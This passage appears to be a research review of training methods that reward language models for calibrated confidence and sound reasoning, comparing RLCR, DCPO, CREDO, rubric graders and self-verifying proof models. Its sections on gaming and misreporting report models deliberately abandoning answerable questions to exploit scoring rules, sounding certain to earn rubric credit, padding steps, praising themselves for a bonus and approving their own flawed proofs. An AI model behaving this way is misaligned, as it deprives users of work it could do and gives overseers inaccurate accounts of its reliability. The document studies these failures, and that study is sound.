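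One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The answer-only model named someone else with 100% confidence. The RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence and wrote in its analysis that the name was not well known in oceanography. The lower confidence gives the user a better warning, but the name is still wrong. The reward never makes declining the best choice, so even a successfully trained model will guess and report low confidence in cases like this.

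### How much the reward contributes

RLCR adds a reward for accurate confidence and a written analysis of uncertainty to ordinary training. Damani and colleagues tested their effects separately at test time. When they told the answer-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a numerical confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement in calibration, and a developer could drop the analysis to reduce inference costs.

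A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained to predict whether the answer-only model's solutions were right, did nearly as well as RLCR on the training task, HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07. On the unfamiliar datasets, its AUROC was only 0.58, against 0.68 for RLCR. The researchers also trained a model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining. When they then forced it to answer and state a confidence, its ECE was 0.31. Rewarding abstention teaches a model whether its confidence is above or below a threshold, but apparently little more.

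The results on mathematics were similar. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, the answer-only model averaged 72.9% accuracy with an ECE of 0.26, and the RLCR model averaged 72.7% with an ECE of 0.10. In another version, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, because the model's own were vague. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions dropped from 50.9% to 43.8% because the model often found the right answer while reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

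### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues dispute that RLCR improves calibration without reducing accuracy. In their experiments it made models less accurate, which they attribute to a conflict between the training updates that improve accuracy and those that improve calibration. Their alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), uses two separate rewards. The reward for correctness changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and the reward for the stated confidence changes only the probabilities of the tokens in that number.

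The confidence reward is the negative distance between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the accuracy of the whole group of attempts. If five of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. Group accuracy varies less from sample to sample than a single outcome, so including it makes the reward signal steadier.

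Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule. If the model in this example can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, an honest report would be about 63%. But a penalty on absolute distance is smallest at the median target, so the model earns the most reward by writing 81% every time.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on competition mathematics and separately on programming. The table shows average results across five mathematics tests and three code tests.

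| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Code accuracy | Code ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 60.4% | 0.248 (token probability) | 51.4% | 0.287 |
| Answer-only, asked for a confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | – | – |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 48.2% | 0.186 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 51.5% | 0.175 |

When the researchers kept DCPO's targets but merged the two rewards again, mathematics accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, so separating the rewards improved both accuracy and calibration.

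Average confidence rose from 0.88 to 0.98 under answer-only training, but these figures seem to be token probabilities, since the positive calibration errors reported with them match the token-probability averages. The positive calibration error of the model's written confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363 because accuracy rose by 11 points. However, the AUROC of the written confidence worsened from 0.61 to 0.53, close to chance.

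### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Most of RLCR's apparent loss on mathematics may come from having to state a confidence. The answer-only model scored three points lower when the prompt asked for a confidence, and RLCR scored only one point below that. But this comparison is slightly unfair to the answer-only model, which was never asked for a confidence in training, and DCPO also had to state one and lost nothing.

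RLCR lost accuracy mainly on hard problems. On MATH-500, RLCR and answer-only training both scored about 90%. On the AIME 2024 competition, RLCR scored 32.8% and answer-only training 42.5%, though that is a difference of only about three of the 30 problems. The reward should produce losses of this kind, because subtracting the Brier score shrinks the gain from improving on questions the model usually misses. The pattern held for Qwen3-14B, where RLCR trailed answer-only training on all five tests.

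The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. Damani and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, on HotpotQA, and its accuracy was 61.8% with RLCR and 62.7% without it. However, they sampled 32 responses per question, while Ma and colleagues sampled eight and used harder problems.

An independent comparison by Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, supports parts of both accounts. They trained Qwen3-8B three times with each method.

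| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Code accuracy | Code ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |

RLCR lost two to three points of accuracy, with standard errors of about one point, so the loss is probably real but modest. DCPO kept its accuracy but lost its lead in calibration, and on mathematics its ECE was no better than that of answer-only training. DCPO's reward for distance, which pushes confidence toward the extremes, could be part of the reason.

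GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likely source of the drop in accuracy. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, four at 10% confidence and four at 20%. Under answer-only reward, the model learns nothing from this group. Under RLCR, the rewards are −0.01 and −0.04, and after the division the advantages are +1 and −1. The update is as strong as one for getting a problem right, and it reinforces everything in the less confident responses, including their reasoning, because of a trivial difference in confidence. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.015 and −0.015. DCPO avoids the problem by not applying the confidence reward to the reasoning.

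The results across studies fit this explanation. Ma and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both describe GRPO with the division and found a loss. Damani and colleagues removed the division and found almost no loss. Tan and colleagues also removed it, and their smallest model lost at most about two points on any of four question sets when the reward was correctness minus the Brier score. Wu and colleagues, at ByteDance, used PPO, which has no group to divide within. Their model solved 39.5% of a set of very hard competition problems, compared with 36.1% after answer-only training. These studies differ in many other ways, so an experiment that changed only the division would be worth running.

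### Giving up on purpose

A badly weighted confidence reward lowers accuracy by far more than two points. Tan and colleagues looked for confidence reward hacking by training three small models with rules that are safe or unsafe in theory. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and on HotpotQA with and without paragraphs removed. Sets of three figures are for easy, medium and hard questions.

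| Reward | DeepMath | HotpotQA, paragraphs removed | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53% / 39% / 42% | 63% / 42% / 21% | 66% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 51% / 38% / 40% | 63% / 42% / 20% | 65% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 23% / 10% | 65% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 0% / 0% / 0% | 20% / 6% / 2% | 65% |
| Brier score alone, negated | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% |

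Doubling the Brier term destroyed performance on DeepMath but had almost no effect on ordinary HotpotQA. Under that rule, an honest attempt has a positive expected reward only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The model usually met that threshold on ordinary HotpotQA, but on DeepMath it got about half the problems right at best, even after answer-only training, so most attempts lost points.

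With some paragraphs removed, the model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than it did with answer-only training. In the last training step, it still attempted some questions but gave up on others. All eight responses to one question were confident attempts at the same company name. On another question, six responses were phrases such as "Unknown" at 0% confidence, and two were "Hog" at 60% and 70%. On a third, the model gave up all eight times.

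"Unknown" is a sensible reply when the evidence is missing, and many users would prefer it to a guess. It counts as hacking here because the designers wanted the model to give its best guess with an honest, low confidence score. The DeepMath result is harder to defend because the model also stopped answering easy problems it could have solved. This resembles the collapse Che and colleagues describe for abstention rewards.

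Unsafe rules don't always cause this behaviour. Qwen3-4B showed no hacking on DeepMath under either unsafe combination. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept its accuracy under the doubled Brier term even on the hardest third of another mathematics set, where it was right only 32% of the time. Damani and colleagues also saw mixed results with the logarithmic score. On HotpotQA it produced an honest model with 59.5% accuracy. On a toy task, the model had to guess the next draw from a five-way lottery after seeing at most five draws. It learned to write an invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. Theory can identify which rules reward this behaviour, but nobody can yet reliably predict which training runs will produce it.

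Safe rules also had side effects. The Brier-log hybrid, which punishes confident mistakes heavily, cut accuracy on DeepMath to 33%, 23% and 29%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the penalty pushed the model toward low-confidence responses early in training. Such responses are correct less often, so the model had fewer correct solutions to learn from.

A more welcome side effect was that some models kept declining questions. On hard HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, Qwen3-4B declined 27% before training, 6% after answer-only training and 25% after training with correctness minus the Brier score. Under the last rule, a model that hasn't yet learned to state low confidence can earn more by declining than by guessing. A guess with a 20% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 70% earns −0.21 on average, whereas "Unknown" at 0% earns nothing. The effect was weak in Gemma 4, a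 small Google model, whose rate of declining fell from 42% to 0.3% under answer-only reward and to 3% under the Brier rule.

In a few runs, the average confidence settled near 10 on a scale of 0 to 100 and stayed there for hundreds of steps. The model's analysis expressed confidence, so the model was probably using a scale of 0 to 10. On these difficult questions, a low number received more reward than an overconfident one, which would have reinforced the mistake. The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs.

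### Told a threshold, or asked for a number

Wu and colleagues compared two ways to make one model suit both cautious and adventurous users. Stating a threshold in the prompt barely changed how often the model abstained. The model declined to answer too often when the prompt encouraged guessing, and still made mistakes when the prompt required certainty. The researchers attribute this to the randomly drawn thresholds, which made the training signal noisy.

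Having the model write a confidence and a program compare it with the user's threshold worked much better. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME. Smoothed ECE is a version of ECE that doesn't depend on how researchers group the answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
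| Answer-only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5, prompted for a confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The trained model was much better than GPT-5 at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, although it solved far fewer problems. GPT-5's calibration error was slightly lower, partly because its accuracy was higher.

### Confidence in single claims

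A long solution can be sound except for one step, and a single confidence score doesn't show which step is wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the same model to divide its final solution into claims and give a confidence and a short reason for each. An interface could then highlight the doubtful claims. The checker still evaluated only the final answer, so the researchers had to combine the claims' confidences into one number before scoring it.

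The experiments combined the model's confidence in each claim into one score for the whole solution, either by multiplying the values or by taking the lowest. Multiplication assumes that errors in different steps are independent, but a wrong solution often contains several related errors. It can also produce a low score without a clear warning on any single step. Ten claims at 80% confidence each give a product of about 11%, which may be right for the whole solution. When the lowest value is used, the score is 11% only if the model gives at least one claim 11%.

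GPT-5 then judged each claim. AUROC for single claims rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the minimum. Smoothed ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.31 with the product and 0.26 with the minimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much lower smoothed ECE of 0.13, but 89% of its claims were right and its stated confidence hardly varied with their accuracy.

The model learned to rate individual steps from a mark on the final answer, which is notable. But under the minimum rule, the reward doesn't depend on the numbers it gives other claims, as long as they stay above the lowest one. Any accuracy in those numbers has to come from elsewhere, such as habits the model already had.

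### From mathematics to facts

If a model learns to estimate its own reliability, the skill should carry over to subjects it wasn't trained on. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, where a model of its size can answer few of the questions correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
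| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

Training on mathematics alone nearly halved the calibration error on factual questions. The paper describes the result as on a par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but that holds only for Gemini. The remaining error of 0.46 is also large. The model is right 6% of the time, so it must be stating an average confidence of about 50%. It is less overconfident than before but would still badly mislead a user.

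Damani and colleagues found a weaker version of the same transfer. Their mathematics-trained RLCR model had an ECE of 0.54 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.84 after answer-only training. It stated lower confidence about obscure facts in general, but with an AUROC of 0.52, its confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Training on HotpotQA, which is closer to SimpleQA, gave an ECE of 0.34 and an AUROC of 0.60.

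### A handful of numbers

Models trained to state confidence tend to use very few values. Fan and colleagues counted how many different cut-offs a user could apply to each model's stated confidence. RLCR had 15 on mathematics and 12 on code, while DCPO had 22 and 10. Half of DCPO's answers on code shared the highest value, so a user could not use stated confidence to select only the most reliable quarter of them.

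The scoring rule encourages some of this. If a model writes 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half for the same answer, its average squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always writes 0.8, so the rule rewards settling on one number for each answer. That doesn't explain why different answers should share the same numbers, and the untrained model already showed this pattern. Damani and colleagues report that RLCR used the full range of confidence on HotpotQA. This is compatible with many answers sharing the same numbers, because about ten well-spaced values are enough to fill a ten-bar chart.

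The model's internal activity contains finer information than the number it writes. Before a model writes "0.9", it assigns a probability to each possible digit. Fan and colleagues averaged over those probabilities instead of using the digit the model wrote, with no further training. On mathematics, this raised the answer-only model's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86, above the 0.83 for RLCR's written numbers. So answer-only training had not removed the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, even though its written confidence showed less of that ability. Averaging did little to improve ECE, which stayed at 0.19 for that model.

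Wu and colleagues found another useful signal in the critic, the part of PPO that predicts each response's reward during training. On BeyondAIME, its prediction at the end of a response had a smoothed ECE of 0.061, compared with 0.177 for written confidence. It transferred less well to SimpleQA, where its error was 0.665, compared with 0.459 for written confidence. It also didn't help with single steps, because it dropped when the model noticed a contradiction rather than at the earlier mistake that had caused it.

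CREDO, a training method from Fan and colleagues, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and takes the probability of the first relative to the second as the model's confidence. This number varies smoothly, so training can adjust it directly toward a target instead of rewarding whichever digits the model samples. When training the answers, CREDO also gives more weight to surprising outcomes, such as a confident mistake.

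In one run on mathematics, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094. Without the extra weight on surprises, accuracy was 72.1% and ECE was 0.122. CREDO offered 372 usable cut-offs on mathematics and 932 on code. When each model answered only the 80% of mathematics questions it was most confident about, CREDO got 96.2% right, DCPO 94.1%, answer-only training 91.5% and RLCR 91.0%. Part of that lead reflects CREDO's higher overall accuracy. Because the model no longer writes out its confidence, the user sees it only if the software reads the two probabilities and displays the result.

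## Training experiments: grading the reasoning

Rewards for abstention and stated confidence usually don't check the reasoning. A model that simplifies 16/64 by canceling the sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. If it reports 99% confidence, it still earns 0.9999 out of 1 under correctness minus the Brier score. Grading the reasoning could catch this error, but it usually requires another model, which also makes mistakes, whereas a simple program can check a numerical answer.

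### How a grader scores reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately. Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so researchers often estimate the labels by sampling. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes a typical method, used for URSA-8B, a model that solves maths problems with diagrams. The researchers took about 553,000 wrong solutions, cut each one off at some step and had the model finish it several times. If any attempt reached the right answer, they counted the step as potentially correct. They repeated this at different steps to find the point after which no attempt succeeded. They also added about 180,000 solutions with right answers and marked every step in them as correct.

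These labels record whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is true, so a false step passes if the model can recover from it. Marking every step of a solution as correct because its final answer is right also teaches the reward model to accept false positives (right answers reached through faulty reasoning), which it might have been expected to catch.

A rubric grader gives the whole solution a single score based on criteria written for that problem. Some developers also have the model grade its own work and reward it for grading accurately.

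### Six ways to be right for the wrong reason

Mang and colleagues first studied what answer-only training produces. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 maths problems, then collected 680 solutions, four for each of 170 competition problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose categories of flawed reasoning in solutions with correct answers, and four PhD students checked the solutions and revised the categories.

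| Flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle steps | A sudden jump from confused working to the right result | 21 |
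| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case the question is about | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | A sign error in a question that asks only for an absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A teacher might take off one mark for failing to rule out *x* = 0, but a miracle step leaves the teacher with no argument to grade.

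One solution contains three of them. The problem asks for every pair of functions *f* and *g*, from positive integers to positive integers, that satisfies

*f*^(*g*(*n*)+1)(*n*) + *g*^(*f*(*n*))(*n*) + *g*(*n*+1) = *f*(*n*+1) + 1

for all *n*, where *f*^*k*(*n*) means applying *f* to *n* a total of *k* times. The only solution is *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1. The model tries two other pairs and finds that both fail at *n* = 1. It then writes down the right pair with no derivation, which is the miracle step. It checks this pair only at *n* = 1, where both sides equal 3, and concludes that it always works. A general check would have taken one line, since both sides equal *n* + 2.

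Finally, the model tries to show that no other pair works. It calculates *f*(*f*(*n*)) as *n*² instead of *n*, and gets *n*² + 1 = *n* + 1, which is false for every *n* above 1. If the calculation were right, it would rule out the model's own answer. The model presents it as proof that the answer is unique, and an answer-only checker gives the solution full marks.

Mang and colleagues also tested four stronger models on 32 problems, with one response per problem. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 14% to 48% of the correct answers, depending on the model: 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. On a geometry problem with four points on a line, all four models' responses left out the different orders in which the points could lie.

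The researchers chose problems on which their own small model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts but never with sound reasoning, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The o4-mini figure may also be too high, because that model's solutions were so brief that the annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether a step was wrong or just missing.

### Whether the model already had the answer

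A flawed derivation could still end in the right answer if the model can produce that answer without deriving it. Mang and colleagues tested this by having the model answer without reasoning. They used beam search, which keeps track of the most probable continuations, to list 64 likely answers to each problem. On the four benchmarks, the list contained the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems. It contained the right answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of false positive.

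The researchers consider memorisation from pretraining a likely contributor. The competition problems are too hard for the model to solve without reasoning, since it gets fewer than 20% of them right in a single attempt even with reasoning. Random guessing isn't enough either, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time.

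But allowing 64 answers makes this a lenient test of memory, and some of the lists look more like estimates. For a problem whose answer is 468, Mang and colleagues show thirteen of the candidates, and twelve of them are multiples of 13, as 468 is. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates include 807, 808 and 810. Nearby values like these seem more likely to come from a model that had narrowed the possibilities using the numbers in the question than from one that remembered the answer. The taxonomy also contains only 21 miracle steps, so if the test used those cases, the gap between 83% and 63% is only about four cases.

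Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the shortcut and memorisation is only correlational. Testing the model on problems written after its training would help distinguish memorisation from good estimation, because the model could still estimate those answers but could not have memorised them. Answer-only reward reinforces the shortcut as strongly as it reinforces a proof, whatever the shortcut's source.

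### Training against a rubric

To reward sound reasoning, Mang and colleagues had Gemini write a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The criteria target the six flaws, for example by requiring the solver to check domain restrictions or link each step to the last. They apply to any valid method, so a proof that a shape is a square can score equally well whether it uses the diagonals or the sides.

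Having Gemini grade every solution during training would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict its scores. This grading model's reward was 1 − |*predicted score* − *Gemini's score*|/10. They then trained the problem-solving model as before, but replaced the answer-only reward with the rubric score, scaled from 0 to 1.

The main result uses Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024 it was 26.7% with answer-only reward and 62.6% with the rubric, or roughly 8 and 19 of the 30 problems. When reasoning was ignored, the shares with at least one right answer were 57.9% and 83.9%. The rubric therefore increased both the number of problems the model could answer correctly and the share of those for which it also gave reasoning Gemini accepted.

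People don't read 1,024 solutions to one problem, though, and the human labels suggest that the reliability of a single right answer changed much less. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 38% of the answer-only model's 403 right answers to competition problems and in 33% of the rubric-trained model's 457.

The widely quoted 71% fall in miracle steps, from 175 to 50, may be overstated. The count excludes every response to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, on the grounds that the rubric could not have corrected those. Rubric training pushes a model toward high rubric scores, so the exclusion probably removes more of the rubric-trained model's responses than of the other model's.

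Errors that don't affect the answer became more common, rising from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions. In one problem, a point goes through the same set of reflections and shifts six times. The answer-only model treated each part of the set as a whole round and got the right point by luck, because every second round returns the point to where it started. The rubric-trained model proved that fact and solved the problem properly, then miscalculated one coordinate in an unnecessary check. Most readers would prefer the second solution, even though both count as false positives.

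### One model in three roles

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the grader and judged the final results. If Gemini tends to miss some kind of flaw, training could teach the problem-solving model to exploit that, and the evaluation would not detect it.

The comparison with human labels partly addresses this concern. Gemini caught 295 of 304 flawed solutions but also rejected 93 of 555 that the annotators considered sound. It rejected about the same share of each model's sound solutions (17% for the rubric-trained model and 16% for the other), and it accepted fewer flawed solutions from the rubric-trained model. It therefore doesn't seem to have favoured the model trained on its own standards. Its wrong rejections make both models look less sound than they are.

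The small grader was less reliable. With rubrics, it detected false positives better than a process reward model (F1 of 0.69 versus 0.38), but 17.6% of the solutions it scored 10 out of 10 were flawed. The researchers didn't test Gemini as a direct grader without rubrics, so some of the improvement may come from Gemini's ability rather than the rubric format.

Giving the grader more information can help. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and gave its grader a full reference solution instead of only the final answer. In one false positive, the model correctly counted four horses in a picture but invented a horse partly hidden by a fence and missed a real one. Over one pass through the training data, false positives made up 8.9% of all responses, which works out to about 15% of those with a right answer.

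| Information given to the grader | False positives caught, 32-billion-parameter grader | False positives caught, 235-billion-parameter grader |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 46% | 51% |
| Final answer | 50% | 55% |
| Full solution | 82% | 82% |

When given the full solution, the smaller grader did as well as the larger one. However, the test favours that setting, because Lu and colleagues built it from responses that the 32-billion-parameter grader had already rejected when given the full solution. The same grader rejected only 82% of them the second time, so its rejections are apparently not always repeatable, which adds noise to the reward.

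### Rewarding steps or answers

A simpler way to grade reasoning in school mathematics is to compare each calculation with a worked solution. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match the reference solution, with a penalty if the model's solution is more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They compared it with an answer-only reward and three mixtures of the two, running each once. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems but the quality of the reasoning on only 45.

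| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Average difference from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | – | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – | – |

By the paper's own figures, the steps-only model gave valid reasoning on about 10 of the 45 problems, compared with 18 for the answer-only model and 25 for the original model. Its output was also less appropriate in length than the answer-only model's. The abstract states the opposite on both counts. The difference of eight problems could be chance, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim about valid reasoning.

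The gain in accuracy is more convincing, although a second run might change its size. Like partial credit for code, a step reward gives a small model something to learn from when it rarely reaches the answer. The step reward also depends partly on the answer, since the last calculation in a worked solution usually produces it.

Rewarding a model for the share of its steps that are right can encourage padding. If two of three steps are right, the share is 67%. Repeating one of the right steps raises it to 75%, if the checker counts the repeat. Palandye and colleagues saw the model trained only on step rewards duplicate steps and digress before returning to the right calculation. GPT-4o, which they used to classify errors, often found contradictions in the model's longer solutions. Adding a small reward for the answer seems to have prevented much of this, though again on only 45 problems.

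### True steps that lead nowhere

In the URSA-8B experiments, by contrast, step rewards made solutions shorter. The researchers added scores from their process reward model to the ordinary reward for a right answer, averaging them over the solution in one version and applying them step by step in the other. Both versions produced solutions with fewer steps and ended up less accurate than plain GRPO.

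The researchers trace this to the training labels. Once a solution has gone wrong, no later step can receive a good label, so the reward model learned to give late steps lower scores in general. A model trained with it can then avoid low scores by writing a few safe observations and stopping early.

In one problem, the adjacent angles AOB, BOC and COD are in the ratio 2:3:4, rays OM and ON bisect AOB and COD, and angle MON is 84°. The problem asks for AOB. The model correctly restated the ratio, noted the two bisectors and proposed to set up an equation. It then multiplied 84° by 2/9 and answered 18.66°. If the three angles are 2*x*, 3*x* and 4*x*, MON is *x* + 3*x* + 2*x* = 6*x*, so *x* is 14° and AOB is 28°. The model's first three steps contain no errors, but they mostly repeat the question.

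This matters for honesty because cautious wording can look like careful reasoning. The model avoided committing to claims that the grader might reject, but it expressed no doubt about its wrong answer.

The researchers' solution, PS-GRPO, uses the process reward model only to detect sharp drops in its score from one step to the next. A wrong answer earns 0, so a model gains nothing by writing safe steps that lead to one. A right answer earns 1, or less if the solution contains a sharp drop. In one geometry solution, the score fell 49%, from 0.90 to 0.46, when the model linked an angle to the wrong arc. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 54.7% before reinforcement learning to 58.2%, and the method beat plain GRPO.

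### When a rubric penalises doubt

A grader can also discourage honesty directly by penalizing expressions of uncertainty. A grading prompt in an appendix to *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* includes a "Certainty" criterion, which requires solutions to be "free of any elements of doubt or speculative reasoning" and lists phrases to avoid, including "more conditions are needed" and "let us assume".

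The researchers used this criterion to filter worked solutions for the earlier fine-tuning stage, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. Gemini 1.5 Flash had written these solutions after being shown the correct answers and told to trust them. When it couldn't find a real derivation, it sometimes wrote that the answer must be trusted, or it assumed whatever would make the answer work. Removing such solutions is reasonable because they are forced arguments for a known result.

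The filter may still have affected the model's honesty. URSA-8B learned from about a million solutions from which the researchers had tried to remove every sign of doubt, including the sentence a person should write when a problem lacks a condition. "Let us assume" is also an ordinary way to begin a proof by contradiction. The researchers didn't test whether the model became less willing to question a problem.

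If the same criterion were used as a reward, so that a solution lost a point for expressing doubt whether or not the doubt was justified, the model would always do better to sound certain. The example rubric that Mang and colleagues gave Gemini creates a milder form of this incentive by giving credit for "a clear, conclusive statement", such as "Therefore, quadrilateral ABCD is a square. Q.E.D." A solver who had proved only that the sides are equal would miss that credit by admitting it but could earn it by bluffing. Another criterion requires a proof without logical gaps, which should penalise the bluff, but only if the grader notices the gap.

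Graders may also reward a model for praising itself, as they did when science answers included claims that they met their rubric. To study this under controlled conditions, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained self-praise, as reported in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

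| Training | Medical questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Rubric reward | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Rubric reward with self-praise bonus | 36.1 | 23.7 |

With the bonus, the model ended up worse at both tasks than before training. On instruction following, it didn't begin to exploit the bonus until about step 478, so a check at step 200 would have missed the problem. By contrast, it began exploiting a bonus for particular words by step 116. Wang and colleagues suggest that self-praise took longer because it was less common in successful responses than in failed ones early in training, so rewards for doing the task well initially worked against it.

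### Paying a model to grade its own proof

A reward based on behaviour can't depend directly on whether a model reports what it believes, because the grader can observe the report but not the belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that rewarding true reports can still make honesty the best policy. For example, if a football referee is paid for each correct decision and a video review checks every one, the referee's best policy is to call what seems most likely to have happened.

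Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They had found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

The researchers first trained a verifier to grade proofs, using examples that experts had scored 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors it listed. To prevent this, the researchers added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checked whether the listed errors existed and justified the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85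 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its proof scores. The meta-verifier itself measured that improvement, so the result is weaker evidence than a comparison by experts would be.

The proof-writing model then produced a proof and an assessment of it. For a response in the required format, the reward was

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*,

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the model's own score and *m* is the meta-verifier's score for the written assessment. If *m* is 1, the possible rewards are as follows.

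| Verifier's score for the proof | Model reports 1 | Model reports 0.5 | Model reports 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A model that has failed to prove something earns 0.24 by admitting it and nothing by claiming success. The weights also give the model no reason to fail deliberately. Suppose a proof has a probability *p* of being complete and is otherwise worthless. If *p* is below one half, the model does best to report a score of 0, which earns 0.24 + 0.52*p* on average, so trying earns more than giving up whenever there is any chance of success. If the two weights were swapped, the average would fall as *p* rose, and the model could gain by writing nonsense and admitting it.

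The rule doesn't reward a model for reporting its degree of doubt. A model that is 60% sure its proof is complete earns an average of 0.144 from the assessment part by reporting 1, 0.12 by reporting 0.5 and 0.096 by reporting 0. It therefore scores highest by declaring the proof complete, as does a model that is 99% sure. Like DCPO's distance-based reward, this is not a proper scoring rule. The middle score also means "minor errors", not "unsure". The model could still express doubt about particular steps in its written analysis, and the prompt allows it to present unresolved problems.

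The results suggest that the model's self-assessments are informative. Shao and colleagues had the model write and revise 32 proofs for each of 31 olympiad problems, then kept the proof it rated highest for each problem. The verifier scored the chosen proofs well above the average of the 32. On problems the model couldn't fully solve, it typically identified the real gaps in its proofs. Experts confirmed the strength of the final system, which used much more computing power to solve five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

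None of this shows how honest the model became. *DeepSeekMath-V2* does not report how often the trained model approves its own flawed proofs, or compare it with a model trained only on proof scores. The model also started as a copy of the verifier, so the two may overlook the same errors. Like rewards for stated confidence, this reward teaches the model to predict the grader's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct.

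### Rewarding a separate confession

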